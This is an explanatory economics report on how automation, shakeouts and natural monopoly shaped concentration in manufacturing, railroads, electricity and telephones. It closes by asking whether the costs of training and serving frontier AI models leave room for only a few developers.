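Employment gives a better clue about automation. Ma and colleagues found that the largest 1 percent of firms by number of workers employed about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century, even as the largest firms' share of sales rose. One explanation they offer is that large firms expanded by adding machines instead of people. In retail and wholesale trade, where there was less scope for automation, the largest firms' share of jobs rose almost as much as their share of sales, which is consistent with this explanation.

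### Robots and the largest manufacturers

Industrial robots allow a more direct test, because a trade federation collects figures on how many each industry uses. *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Firooz, Liu and Wang, relates robots per thousand workers to the share of sales that went to the top 1 percent of publicly traded firms in 12 American manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. That share averaged about 31 percent.

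They found that one standard deviation more robots was associated with a top-firm share about 5 percentage points higher, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. One standard deviation is a very large increase here, to roughly ten times as many robots per worker.

That correlation might have another cause. A surge in demand, for example, could enrich an industry's leading firms and also lead them to buy robots. Firooz and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that should be related to American robot use but not otherwise connected to American concentration. It was the number of robots per worker one year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries adopted robots sooner, partly because their populations were ageing faster. The economists predicted American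 robot use from the European figures, then compared the predictions with the top firms' share of sales. The estimated effect rose to between 9 and 10 points, almost a third of the average share. They found no significant link between robots and the top firms' share of employment with either method.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The sample covers only twelve industries, and the European figures predict American robot use only weakly, although the link with sales holds up under a statistical test designed for weak instruments. The sample also leaves out car manufacturing, a likely heavy user of robots, because it had too few publicly traded firms. A worldwide change in an industry could have affected both robot use and concentration in Europe and America. Firooz and colleagues warn against reading the result as direct evidence that robots cause concentration.

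European data show a similar pattern. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner, 2020) combined robot counts with company accounts from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden for 2004 to 2013. In industries that added robots, productivity rose among the fifth of firms that were already most productive and did not change significantly among the others. The tenth of firms with the highest markups (prices relative to costs) raised them further, while firms in the middle and bottom of the range had to lower theirs. Sales shifted toward highly productive firms that spent a small part of their revenue on wages.

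Südekum and colleagues had no data on which firms bought robots, so they could not check directly whether the firms that gained were the ones that automated. American survey data help to fill that gap. Between 2016 and 2018, 5.1 percent of firms in the largest 1 percent of their industry used robots, compared with 1.7 percent of firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles by size.

Both robot studies measure concentration among firms that use automation, not among firms that make it. They could help predict whether AI will concentrate retailing or medicine, but are little help in predicting how many companies will develop frontier models.

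### When cheaper robots help smaller firms

Firooz and colleagues also built a model to explain why robots might favour large firms. Each firm can produce with workers alone or pay a fixed cost every period to also use robots, which lowers its marginal cost. A large firm spreads the fixed cost over more sales, so it is more likely to automate. Its lower marginal cost then lets it expand further.

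A simplified example shows what happens as robots become cheaper. Suppose a product costs $10 a unit to make without robots, and running robots has a fixed cost of $1 million a year. One firm makes a million units a year and another makes 200,000.

| Price of robots | Unit cost with robots, before the fixed cost | Large firm's saving | Small firm's saving | Who automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $6.00 | $4.0 million | $0.8 million | Large firm only |
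| Lower | $5.50 | $4.5 million | $0.9 million | Large firm only |
| Very low | $4.00 | $6.0 million | $1.2 million | Both firms |

The first price cut widens the large firm's advantage in marginal cost from $4.00 to $4.50 a unit, because the small firm still can't justify the fixed cost. The second cut removes the advantage, because the small firm now automates too. Cheaper robots thus help firms that already use them, but also lead other firms to automate and take sales from those early users. Whether concentration rises or falls depends on how many firms are close to the point where robots become worthwhile.

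Firooz and colleagues set the model's values to match American manufacturing, where 8.7 percent of firms used robots and those firms employed 45 percent of the workers. In the model, a 40 percent fall in the price of robots, about as much as it fell between 2002 and 2016, raised the top 1 percent of firms' share of sales from 26.2 to 27.7 percent. The average four-firm ratio in manufacturing rose by about 3 points between 1997 and 2012, so they credit robots with about half of the increase. That fraction depends heavily on how they model demand. Under the simpler assumption that firms do not raise their markups as they grow, robots would explain 95 percent of the increase, a result they consider implausible.

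The fixed cost of adopting robots matters most in the model. Without it, every firm uses robots and their price doesn't affect concentration. When there is a fixed cost, concentration rises as robots become cheaper, but once they are cheap enough for medium-sized firms to use widely, a further fall in price can reduce the top firms' share. American manufacturing was probably far from that point, since more than nine in ten firms had no robots. The prediction that very cheap automation lowers concentration therefore comes only from the model, and it assumes that the fixed cost stays low enough for medium-sized firms to pay.

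### Shakeouts in cars, tyres and televisions

Südekum and colleagues looked only at firms that stayed in business throughout a five-year period, so they could not measure the effect of firms entering or leaving. Many young industries became concentrated mainly because most firms left. The number of firms grew at first and then fell sharply, a pattern economists call a shakeout. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, examined four severe American shakeouts, in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. The figures below come from the slides of a later talk, Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*.

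| Product | Most US makers at one time | US makers after the shakeout | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, with over 80 percent of the market in 1930 |
| Tyres | 278 | 43 | Goodyear, Uniroyal, Goodrich and Firestone, with over 70 percent in 1930 |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | RCA, Zenith and General Electric |

The number of car makers fell even though the market kept growing, whereas in chicken processing, growing demand left room for many large plants. Klepper's explanation for the difference is that a firm's size affects how much it gains from innovation. If an engineer finds a way to make a car for $1 less, the idea is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes a million cars a year, but only $10,000 to one that makes 10,000. The larger company can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs and improves its cars, so it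 grows and can afford still more research. Eventually new firms can't compete, and small firms that entered late have to leave.

Entry dates support this. Of the 105 firms that began making tyres between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leaders. Of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925, only 5 did, and almost no firms entered after that. In televisions, 7 of the 72 firms that entered between 1946 and 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that entered over the next nine years. Prior experience may also have helped some early leaders, since those in televisions were mostly radio manufacturers and those in tyres were mostly rubber companies. Klepper (2002), in *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly*, tested the effects of both experience and entry date on how long firms survived.

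This explanation does not require a natural monopoly. Several car makers survived for decades, and the leaders' head start in research was enough to keep others out.

Other economists trace the tyre shakeout to a single invention. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald argue that new technology first attracts firms to an industry and later drives out those that fail to adopt the next advance. They estimated their model on American tyre makers and found that car sales did not appear to explain the shakeout of the 1920s. They found more support for the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, as the cause. If they are right, a shakeout could follow a single breakthrough, without the leaders pulling further ahead each year. But longer-lasting cord tyres also took over the market in the 1920s, so it is difficult to attribute the shakeout to one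 machine.

Klepper also describes industries in which early leaders lost their position or no shakeout occurred. Ford overtook Locomobile, an early leader in cars. General Electric and RCA were early leaders in semiconductors, but later leaders included Intel and AMD. Many of the new leaders were spinoffs, companies founded by people who had left established firms in the same industry. Lasers are his exception to the pattern of shakeouts, probably because lasers for surgery, welding and communications are quite different products, and leading in one gives a firm little advantage in another.

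The car and tyre makers developed many of their own products and production methods, so they, like the seed companies, resemble AI developers more closely than the manufacturers that bought robots do.

### Could AI make large firms easier to run?

Most automation so far has replaced workers who make things or process information, while managers still had to decide what each branch of a company should do. AI might make some of those decisions, which would weaken one of the usual limits on firm size.

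The economist Friedrich Hayek described that limit in 1945, when he argued that no central planner could run an economy well. Much of the knowledge planners would need is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay more for fresh bread, and a haulier knows which lorries will return half empty. Large companies face a smaller version of this problem, which is also one reason farming stayed in the hands of families.

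Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens this limit. It can turn local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send to headquarters, and it can process far more of that data than any human manager could. They give the example of Walmart, which can use detailed sales records from its stores to learn things about customers that only a local shopkeeper would once have known.

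The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge, the managers should own their cafés. They could then make money from what they know even if their relationship with headquarters broke down, so they have more reason to learn it. Headquarters would gain nothing from owning a café that it doesn't know how to run.

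If AI makes the knowledge transferable, whether central ownership produces more depends on two quantities. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more when λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could obtain half the value alone, this condition requires λ to be above 2.5. If they could obtain only a tenth, it requires λ to be above 1.3. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

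Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that powerful AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The prediction about concentration is the weakest, because their model covers ways of running one business and leaves out competing chains. Ten large café chains might replace thousands of independent cafés and still compete with one another in every town. AI could also raise α, because a manager whose software handles purchasing, accounts and advertising needs a headquarters less than one who does that work by hand. Kwon and colleagues suggest that generative AI could make large enterprises easier to manage, or that decentralised coordination might eventually become efficient.

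The early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review is largely consistent with their predictions. But much of it links concentration to earlier information technology, and they acknowledge that it does not yet reflect the changes transformative AI could bring. The robot studies end in 2013 and 2018, and the long-run records of large firms end by 2020, all before ChatGPT's release. Medvi, the two-person telehealth startup, is evidence against concentration, but it is a single case.

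Evidence from earlier software suggests that AI's effect on concentration depends on whether firms build their own systems or buy them. Südekum and colleagues cite research by James Bessen, who found that industries became more concentrated as firms made more use of proprietary information systems. These systems have a high fixed cost, which favours large firms. A small business can instead pay for a general AI model by the month or by the query, which makes it more like a manufacturer in a market where robots have become very cheap. But the subscription may cost less than reorganising records, retraining staff and checking the results. If firms have to do all this before AI is much use to them, large firms will again find it easier to pay.

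## Why did railroads, electricity and telephones end up in so few hands?

Cars and tyres ended up with a few makers though neither industry was a natural monopoly. Railroads, electricity and telephones partly were, and economists developed the idea largely to explain them. One track between two towns, or one set of wires along a street, costs less than two. But that doesn't explain why seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's rail mileage, or why one company ran most of its telephones. Owners gained this control by merging and refusing to connect with rivals, and the law sometimes helped them. New technology later brought competition back to power generation and long-distance calling, while local wires mostly stayed with one owner.

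### Railroads

Most of a railroad's costs come before the first train runs. The company has to buy land, level it, build bridges and lay rails, usually with borrowed money, and it owes the same interest whether it runs one train a day or twenty. Carrying one more ton of grain on a train that is leaving anyway costs very little.

Suppose carrying each extra ton of grain from Chicago to New York costs a railroad $2 in fuel, wages and wear, and the railroad needs another $3 a ton to repay the loans for its track. If it has the only line, it can charge $5 or more. If a rival builds a parallel line and there isn't enough grain to fill both, each railroad will carry a ton for $2.50 rather than lose it, because that still leaves 50 cents toward its loans. The rate falls toward $2, and neither railroad can repay its lenders.

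Governments in America and Britain often chartered several companies to build along the same route and encouraged them to compete. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, describes how the companies built too much track, then fought price wars until all but one went bankrupt or they all merged. The United States had 35,000 miles of track in 1865 and more than twice that by 1873, according to the magazine Farm Collector. A financial panic that year cut off money for new lines, and many railroads failed.

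Bankruptcy often made the price wars worse. Nobody can move a railroad to a better market, so a court-appointed manager usually kept the trains running. A bankrupt line that had stopped paying interest could cover its costs at $2.50 a ton, while a solvent competitor that still had to pay interest could not.

Railroads tried to end rate wars by forming pools, which were agreements to share traffic or revenue. Members cheated with secret discounts, and courts would not enforce the agreements. Some railroad men therefore sought federal help. *The Progressive Era*, by the libertarian historian Murray Rothbard and published by the Mises Institute, reports that a Pennsylvania Railroad director called in 1877 for the federal government to fix rates. It adds that by 1879 pool executives broadly agreed that their pools needed government enforcement. Congress instead banned pooling in 1887. Ten years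 later the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Antitrust Act also covered agreements on rates. Railroads that wanted to stop competing then had a strong reason to come under common ownership.

Railroads with about a quarter of the country's mileage went bankrupt in the depression of the 1890s, which gave bankers an opportunity to take control of them. The banker J.P. Morgan took over failed lines, put in new capital, cut costs and arranged agreements with competing railroads. According to *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia article, he usually then placed control in a voting trust, a small group of investors who ran the company for some years and made sure it kept to the agreements. Morgan built the Southern Railway this way and reorganised the Erie and the Northern Pacific.

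Economies of scale explain why parallel lines between the same towns rarely both made money, but they explain less well why the railroads ended up in seven groups. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the Union Pacific to give up its controlling stake in the Southern Pacific, and the two ran as separate railroads until 1996. If only a combined company could have covered its costs, at least one of them should have failed long before then.

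National figures also understate railroads' power over their customers. If the seven groups had been equal in size, the four largest would have held 38 percent of the mileage, and the seven together would have added only about 635 points to the HHI, far below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. But a farmer could use only the lines that passed nearby, and many towns had just one. Railroads often charged more for a short trip from such a town than for a longer trip between cities with several lines.

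Governments had encouraged duplicate rail lines, so exclusive territories had little to do with how railroad concentration began. Congress did not require federal permission to build a new line until 1920. That requirement protected existing railroads.

The natural monopoly in railroads was the track. Canals and turnpikes usually had one owner and many competing carriers, and reformers tried to run railroads the same way. McNish reports that these schemes were hard to coordinate, since trains on one track can't steer around each other. Each railroad therefore ran its own trains, which extended its monopoly from the track to the service. In the twentieth century, trucks brought back the older arrangement, with many carriers competing on public roads. McNish concludes that the test for natural monopoly should apply to an asset or a service, not to a whole firm.

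### Electricity

The electricity business began with many small companies because power could not travel far. Thomas Edison's early stations supplied low-voltage direct current, which lost most of its power within about half a mile. When Edison's former secretary, Samuel Insull, became head of a small Chicago company in 1892, its power station was one of about 20 in the city, according to a PBS profile. Alternating current then let companies send power much farther, because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use.

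Insull saw that a larger company could also use its equipment better. Electricity is hard to store, so a company needs enough generators for its busiest moment, and most of them stand idle the rest of the time. Engineers measure this by the load factor, average output as a share of peak output. In a 1916 speech published in *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (Insull, 1916), he described a city whose demand peaked in the afternoon and a surrounding district whose demand peaked in the morning. Two companies served them, each with enough generators for its own peak, when one company could have used the same generators for both.

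Insull therefore looked for customers who would use power when others did not. In PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*, Platt, a historian, says that streetcar companies gave Insull a large, steady contract, which helped him borrow money for a new station. Insull then offered ice makers cheap power at night and gave 10,000 electric irons to households that signed up.

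Insull estimated that his company supplied 46 percent of the power that Chicago could possibly buy from it, at a load factor of 40 or 41 percent. Supplying all of it would raise the load factor to between 50 and 60 percent and cut the cost of interest and depreciation by about a third. He also calculated that users in the country's settled areas would need 68 to 70 million horsepower if supplied separately, but that their combined demand would peak at about 47 million. Insull had an obvious interest in these figures, but his reasoning is sound.

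Larger generators were also cheaper to run. The biggest units in Insull's stations had a capacity of 160 kilowatts in 1887, 5,000 in 1903 and 35,000 in 1915. The jump in 1903 came from the steam turbine, which spins smoothly, whereas the older engines pounded up and down and could be built only so large. Over the years, his company cut the coal it burned for each kilowatt-hour from about seven pounds to 2.7.

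A company serving a small part of Chicago could not keep a large turbine busy. Brewminate's *Powering a Generation* explains that Insull bought competing firms for this reason, often turned their generating stations into substations, and supplied their customers from his large turbines. Buying a rival gave him the demand that made the next turbine worthwhile. By about 1909, a single network served the city.

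Howorka (1981), in *Econometric Estimates of Scale Economies in Electric Power Generation*, points out that utilities can also get these savings without merging, by connecting their systems, sharing reserve generators and taking turns building large plants. Differences in the timing of demand are a reason to coordinate over a wide area, but not necessarily under one owner. In practice, though, neighbouring companies found it difficult to divide the gains, and large ones hesitated to help small ones that might become rivals.

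### Exclusive territories and holding companies

Insull wanted state regulation. In 1898 he urged other electricity companies to accept control of their rates in return for exclusive territories. In the 1916 speech he predicted that a regulator would one day stop factories from wastefully generating their own power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the view that states began regulating to shield utilities from competition rather than to correct a market failure. Insull's enthusiasm fits that view but doesn't prove it, because if one set of wires really is cheaper, an exclusive territory can both lower costs and enrich its holder.

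The savings from a single set of wires are hard to measure because few places had more than one. In a rare comparison published in 1977, the economist Walter Primeaux matched municipal electric companies that faced a competitor with similar ones that did not, and found significantly lower costs per kilowatt-hour where there was competition. Towns that kept two companies may have been unusual, so this does not prove that two sets of wires are generally cheaper. But it suggests that a monopoly can waste as much through slack management as it saves by not duplicating poles and wires.

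Elsewhere the industry was still spreading to new towns. The number of private electric systems grew from about 2,800 in 1900 to 6,500 in 1920, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*. In the 1920s holding companies, formed to own shares in other companies, bought control of many of these systems. Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to the encyclopedia article *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

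Owners could control a great deal of property with a small investment by stacking one holding company on another. In the hypothetical pyramid below, each company raises half its money from bonds and half from voting shares, and an owner needs half of a company's voting shares to control it.

| Company | Assets | Voting shares | Stake needed for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local utility | $64 million | $32 million | $16 million |
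| Lower holding company | $16 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| Upper holding company | $4 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Suppose an investor with $1 million controls a $64 million utility through two holding companies, one above the other. If the utility earns 6 percent on its assets and all the bonds pay 5 percent, the investor earns about 13 percent after every company pays its bondholders. If the utility's earnings fall by 40 percent, it can still pay its own bondholders, but the lower holding company receives about $350,000 and owes $400,000 in interest. It defaults, and the company above it gets nothing.

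Many real pyramids failed this way during the Depression. According to the SEC Historical Society, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion in securities went into bankruptcy or receivership after the 1929 crash. Insull's empire fell in 1932, when it and two other groups controlled nearly half of the country's electricity. Kshirsagar estimates that investors lost over $2 billion in its collapse. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility at the centre of the empire, survived.

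Holding companies achieved some savings by sharing engineering and financial services among their utilities, but utilities a thousand miles apart could not share a turbine. After Congress passed a law against pyramids of utility holding companies in 1935, federal officials spent decades breaking them up. The local utilities kept their exclusive territories. Finance therefore contributed more to national concentration, while the law and the cost of wires contributed more to local monopoly.

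### When power plants stopped being natural monopolies

Electricity generation looked like a natural monopoly as long as bigger companies kept producing more cheaply. In 1976 the economists Christensen and Greene tested whether that was still true by estimating how generating costs varied with company output in 1955 and 1970. In 1955 nearly every company could have lowered its average cost by growing. By 1970 most of the country's electricity came from companies so large that growing further would have saved almost nothing.

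The flat part of the cost curve began at about 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which *Electric Utilities* (Huettner and Landon, 1978) equates with about 3,800 megawatts of capacity. Americans used about 1.5 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1970, so the country had room for roughly 75 companies of that size. Much of the change came from demand, which had nearly tripled since 1955. As in chicken processing, efficient producers were large, but the market had grown enough to hold many of them.

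Some economists thought this threshold was too high, and others thought it was too low. Huettner and Landon objected that the estimate covered only generation, which left out about half of a utility's costs, and that it treated loosely connected holding companies as single firms. They studied 74 utilities in 1971 and found that costs eventually rose with size. They estimated that running costs were lowest at around 1,500 megawatts, less than half of Christensen and Greene's threshold.

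Howorka reached the opposite conclusion. Some companies in the 1970 data had plants from the 1920s and others had new ones, and some used their capacity much more fully than others. After allowing for unused capacity, Howorka found significant economies of scale for almost all the companies in the sample and warned against radically restructuring the industry.

Later evidence favours Christensen and Greene on the direction of change. In a 2019 reanalysis listed in FORRT's replication database under *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, Bernstein and Parmeter found that the advantages of scale in generation declined between 1955 and 1996. Technology also reduced the efficient size of a plant. Gas-fired plants that reuse their waste heat spread from the 1980s and could compete at a few hundred megawatts. Better transmission lines also let buyers reach more distant plants.

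Competition still depended on changes in the law, because a utility that owned the only transmission lines could refuse to carry a rival's power. In 1978 Congress made utilities buy electricity from some independent producers. The wires remained a monopoly, but in 1996 federal regulators required owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power on equal terms. This was 26 years after 1970, the year for which Christensen and Greene found most generation on the flat part of the cost curve.

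### Telephones

The telephone monopoly began with the patent Alexander Graham Bell obtained in 1876. His company used its patents to keep competitors out until the main ones expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, first in towns and farming areas that Bell had neglected and later in large cities. The number of telephones in the country rose from under 300,000 in 1893 to about 6 million in 1907, when the independents had almost half of them.

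Economies of scale played a smaller part in telephones than in electricity. A telephone company needed a wire to each customer, so adding customers meant adding many more wires. It also needed operators to connect calls by hand, and their job became harder as the switchboard grew because they had to be able to connect any line to any other. The cost per customer therefore often rose as a company grew. Some duplication was still wasteful, since two companies in one town had to put up two sets of poles.

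Large telephone companies had an advantage mostly because their customers could call more people. A network of n telephones allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people to talk, so 1,000 customers make 499,500 pairs. If two companies have 500 customers each and refuse to connect, only 249,500 pairs can talk, about half as many. Bell generally refused to connect with independents that competed with it, so many businesses had to pay for two telephones. Bell also had the best long-distance lines, which gave customers another reason to choose it over a local rival.

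AT&T, by then the parent of the Bell companies, changed its approach in 1907, when bankers allied with Morgan took control and brought in Theodore Vail as president. Vail argued that the country should have one telephone system. AT&T bought independents and a controlling stake in Western Union, the main telegraph company. The remaining independents complained to the Justice Department, which threatened an antitrust case.

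AT&T settled in 1913 with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. The company promised to sell its stake in Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval, and to let independents connect to its long-distance lines. But it did not have to connect local calls with a rival in the same town, so customers in towns with two companies still had to choose one or pay for both.

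The settlement did little to preserve local competition. Bell and the independents exchanged customers so that each would have a town to itself. State commissions often favoured one company per town, to avoid duplicate wires and bills. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them, which they nearly always did. By the 1930s Bell had about 80 percent of the country's telephones, and most of the rest belonged to companies that had their own territories and connected to Bell's long-distance network.

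Mergers and the refusal to connect competing networks did most to end telephone competition, and the law then kept it from returning. Bankruptcy mattered much less than it had for the railroads. Network effects did not make a single owner inevitable. Customers of competing mobile companies can call one another today because the companies connect their networks. If AT&T had been required to connect local calls with its competitors in 1913, the larger network would have lost its main advantage for customers, though the cost of duplicate poles would have remained.

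### How long-distance calling reopened

Long-distance service once needed a continuous line of copper wire across the country, and few routes had enough calls to pay for two lines. After the Second World War, microwave radio let a company carry calls between cities through a chain of towers about 25 to 30 miles apart, without buying a strip of land for the whole route. In 1969 federal regulators allowed a small company called MCI to build such a system between Chicago and St Louis.

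MCI still needed AT&T's local wires to reach most customers. AT&T had a reason to make access difficult, and the dispute contributed to the government's antitrust case against it. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies and kept its long-distance business. The local companies then had to give AT&T's rivals connections equal to AT&T's own. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by the end of the 1990s.

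Competition then ran into the problem that had ruined the railroads. Several companies laid fibre-optic cable along similar routes, and once a cable is in the ground, carrying one more call costs almost nothing. Kshirsagar recounts that several newer local carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and that WorldCom, which had bought MCI, failed in 2002. Verizon later absorbed MCI, and a few large carriers came to own most broadband infrastructure. Long-distance service was no longer a natural monopoly, but high fixed costs and excess capacity still drove companies to merge.

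### Why concentration lasted

In all three industries, a new company had to duplicate the incumbent's expensive network to compete for the same customers. A second railroad needed its own route, and a second electric company needed poles on every street it served. This cost protected incumbents even after they became inefficient, because a rival had to win enough customers in one town to pay for its wires there.

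Long-lived equipment further protected incumbents from new competitors. Kshirsagar notes that power plants and transmission lines from the 1920s and 1930s could last 40 or 50 years. An incumbent that had already paid for its lines could cut its prices to little more than its running costs until an entrant gave up. But when technology was improving quickly, companies sometimes replaced equipment much sooner. Insull scrapped his first four large turbines after a few years to install bigger ones. The change cost over a million dollars and, he thought, paid for itself in about three years. Short-lived equipment can therefore favour the leader too, when only the leader has enough customers to justify each replacement.

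Customers could rarely switch providers. A household had one electric line, and moving to another town for a cheaper bill made no sense. Sitaraman calls this a functional monopoly, where a firm has an effective monopoly at the point of sale or over a group of users, even if many other firms exist elsewhere.

Governments also protected the incumbents by granting exclusive territories, limiting entry and approving mergers. In electricity generation and long-distance calling, this protection outlasted the costs that had justified it. New technology made competition possible in both, but rivals could not reach many customers until the law required incumbents to share their wires.

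AI developers have much less protection of this kind. They reach customers over internet connections that other companies have built, so a new developer does not have to lay its own wires. No government gives a developer an exclusive territory. A customer can send the next query to a different model, although a business that has built its software around one model may find it harder to switch. If frontier AI ends up in as few hands as the telephone did, the cause will more likely be the cost of making the models, which each developer has to pay repeatedly.

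## Do the costs of frontier AI leave room for only a few firms?

The cost of developing frontier models probably leaves room for several firms but not for many. Quite a few large companies could pay for one training run, but far fewer could keep paying for the research, staff and chips needed to match the leaders every year, and the leaders raise that spending as their revenue grows. Answering customers' queries is also expensive, but competing developers do not duplicate that cost, so AI is less like a railroad than it first appears.

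### The case for a natural monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argues, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that the average computing cost of a query keeps falling as the number of queries grows, so one firm can serve everyone at the lowest cost. Two years later, Narechania and Sitaraman added that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even though the technology changes quickly. If so, concentration is unlikely to dissolve by itself.

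According to Korinek and Vipra, large training runs became a safer investment once researchers found scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing power. Spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for about fifteen years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $950 million two years later and $9 billion four years later. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, since no industry can grow faster than the whole economy for long.

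Hiring skilled staff is another obstacle for newcomers. Researchers want to work where they will have plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a new developer has to pay them extra to leave a leading company. Data has also become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to copy web pages, while Google and Meta can train on material from their own services, such as YouTube and Facebook.

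A general model also has economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Suppose training a general model costs 100 and adapting it to one use, such as checking contracts or tutoring children, costs 5. One developer could cover ten uses for 150, while ten specialists, each training its own model, would spend 1,050. The specialists would do better to buy access to the general model, leaving many firms selling applications and few making models.

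Korinek and Vipra conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as the cost of a frontier model rises. They think this helps explain several deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

But they also found the market open to anyone with enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. They expect both the market and the cost of the models to grow, but are unsure which will grow faster.

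The analyses that Goldstein and Salib answer include *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 assessment by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for RAND, a policy research organisation. Goldstein and Salib object that all these analyses came before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released cheap near-frontier models, and before developers began to improve models mainly through practice on problems. The objection is slightly too sweeping, because Korinek and Vipra had already noted in November 2024 that simulated environments and machine-generated data were becoming more important in training.

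### What frontier developers spend

Estimates of training costs usually cover only the computing power for the final run, which produces the finished model, and leave out the experiments that come before it. The GPT-4 figure below comes from Goldstein and Salib, the Gemini figure from Korinek and Vipra, and the other two from Du (2026), *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training cost |
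|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | over $100 million |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Google | $130 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | $5.4 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | OpenAI | $340 million |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and estimates of its cost run as high as $1 billion. The DeepSeek figure suggests that a firm can catch up for much less than it costs to lead.

These figures cover only a small part of what a frontier AI company spends. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run equals 1 percent of that. The rest includes experimental runs, research staff, marketing and the computing power used to answer users' queries.

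OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), but the company still spends more than it earns. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

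Anthropic's finances look quite different. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts its cash flow for those six months at $3.9 billion and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. So at least one frontier developer has found enough customers to cover its costs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition must ruin every firm.

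Both companies plan to spend much more on computing power. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Accounts of Anthropic's share prospectus give very different totals for its commitments, presumably because they count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports $441 billion; Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports up to $567 billion; and Mowshowitz reports roughly $800 billion.

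A developer could enter the market without spending these sums, because much of the money will pay for chips that serve customers, and a developer with a tenth of the customers needs roughly a tenth of those chips. But long contracts can turn this into a fixed cost, which a developer owes however much it sells. If demand fell short of expectations, developers with idle chips might cut their prices to little more than the cost of electricity, much as railroads with half-empty trains cut their freight rates.

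### Why a query costs more than a ton of grain

A railroad with spare room on a train could carry another ton of grain at little extra cost, but an AI developer needs chips, memory and electricity for every query. Du points out that the cost of each query falls when chips handle many queries together and stay busy, just as Insull's power stations produced electricity more cheaply when they were busy all day. Once the chips reach capacity, though, serving more customers requires more chips.

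Serving users can take as much computing power as training the model did. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) estimates that training a model with n parameters on d tokens, which are short pieces of words, takes about 6nd arithmetic operations, and that producing t tokens for users takes about 2nt. The two are equal when t = 3d, whatever the size of the model. A developer that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens would therefore use as much computing power again once it had produced 60 trillion tokens for users.

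ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If each received 10,000 tokens a week, the total would pass 60 trillion in less than seven weeks. The formula leaves out experiments and the further training that now follows basic training, so it understates what developers spend before release. Even so, a popular model soon costs more to run than its final training run did.

Two developers that split the customers need about as many chips to answer queries as one developer serving them all, so a second developer duplicates only the cost of developing the model. Goldstein and Salib estimate that OpenAI spends perhaps $1 billion on training and about $5 billion a year on answering queries, and has over $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second developer would raise the industry's total cost by about a sixth.

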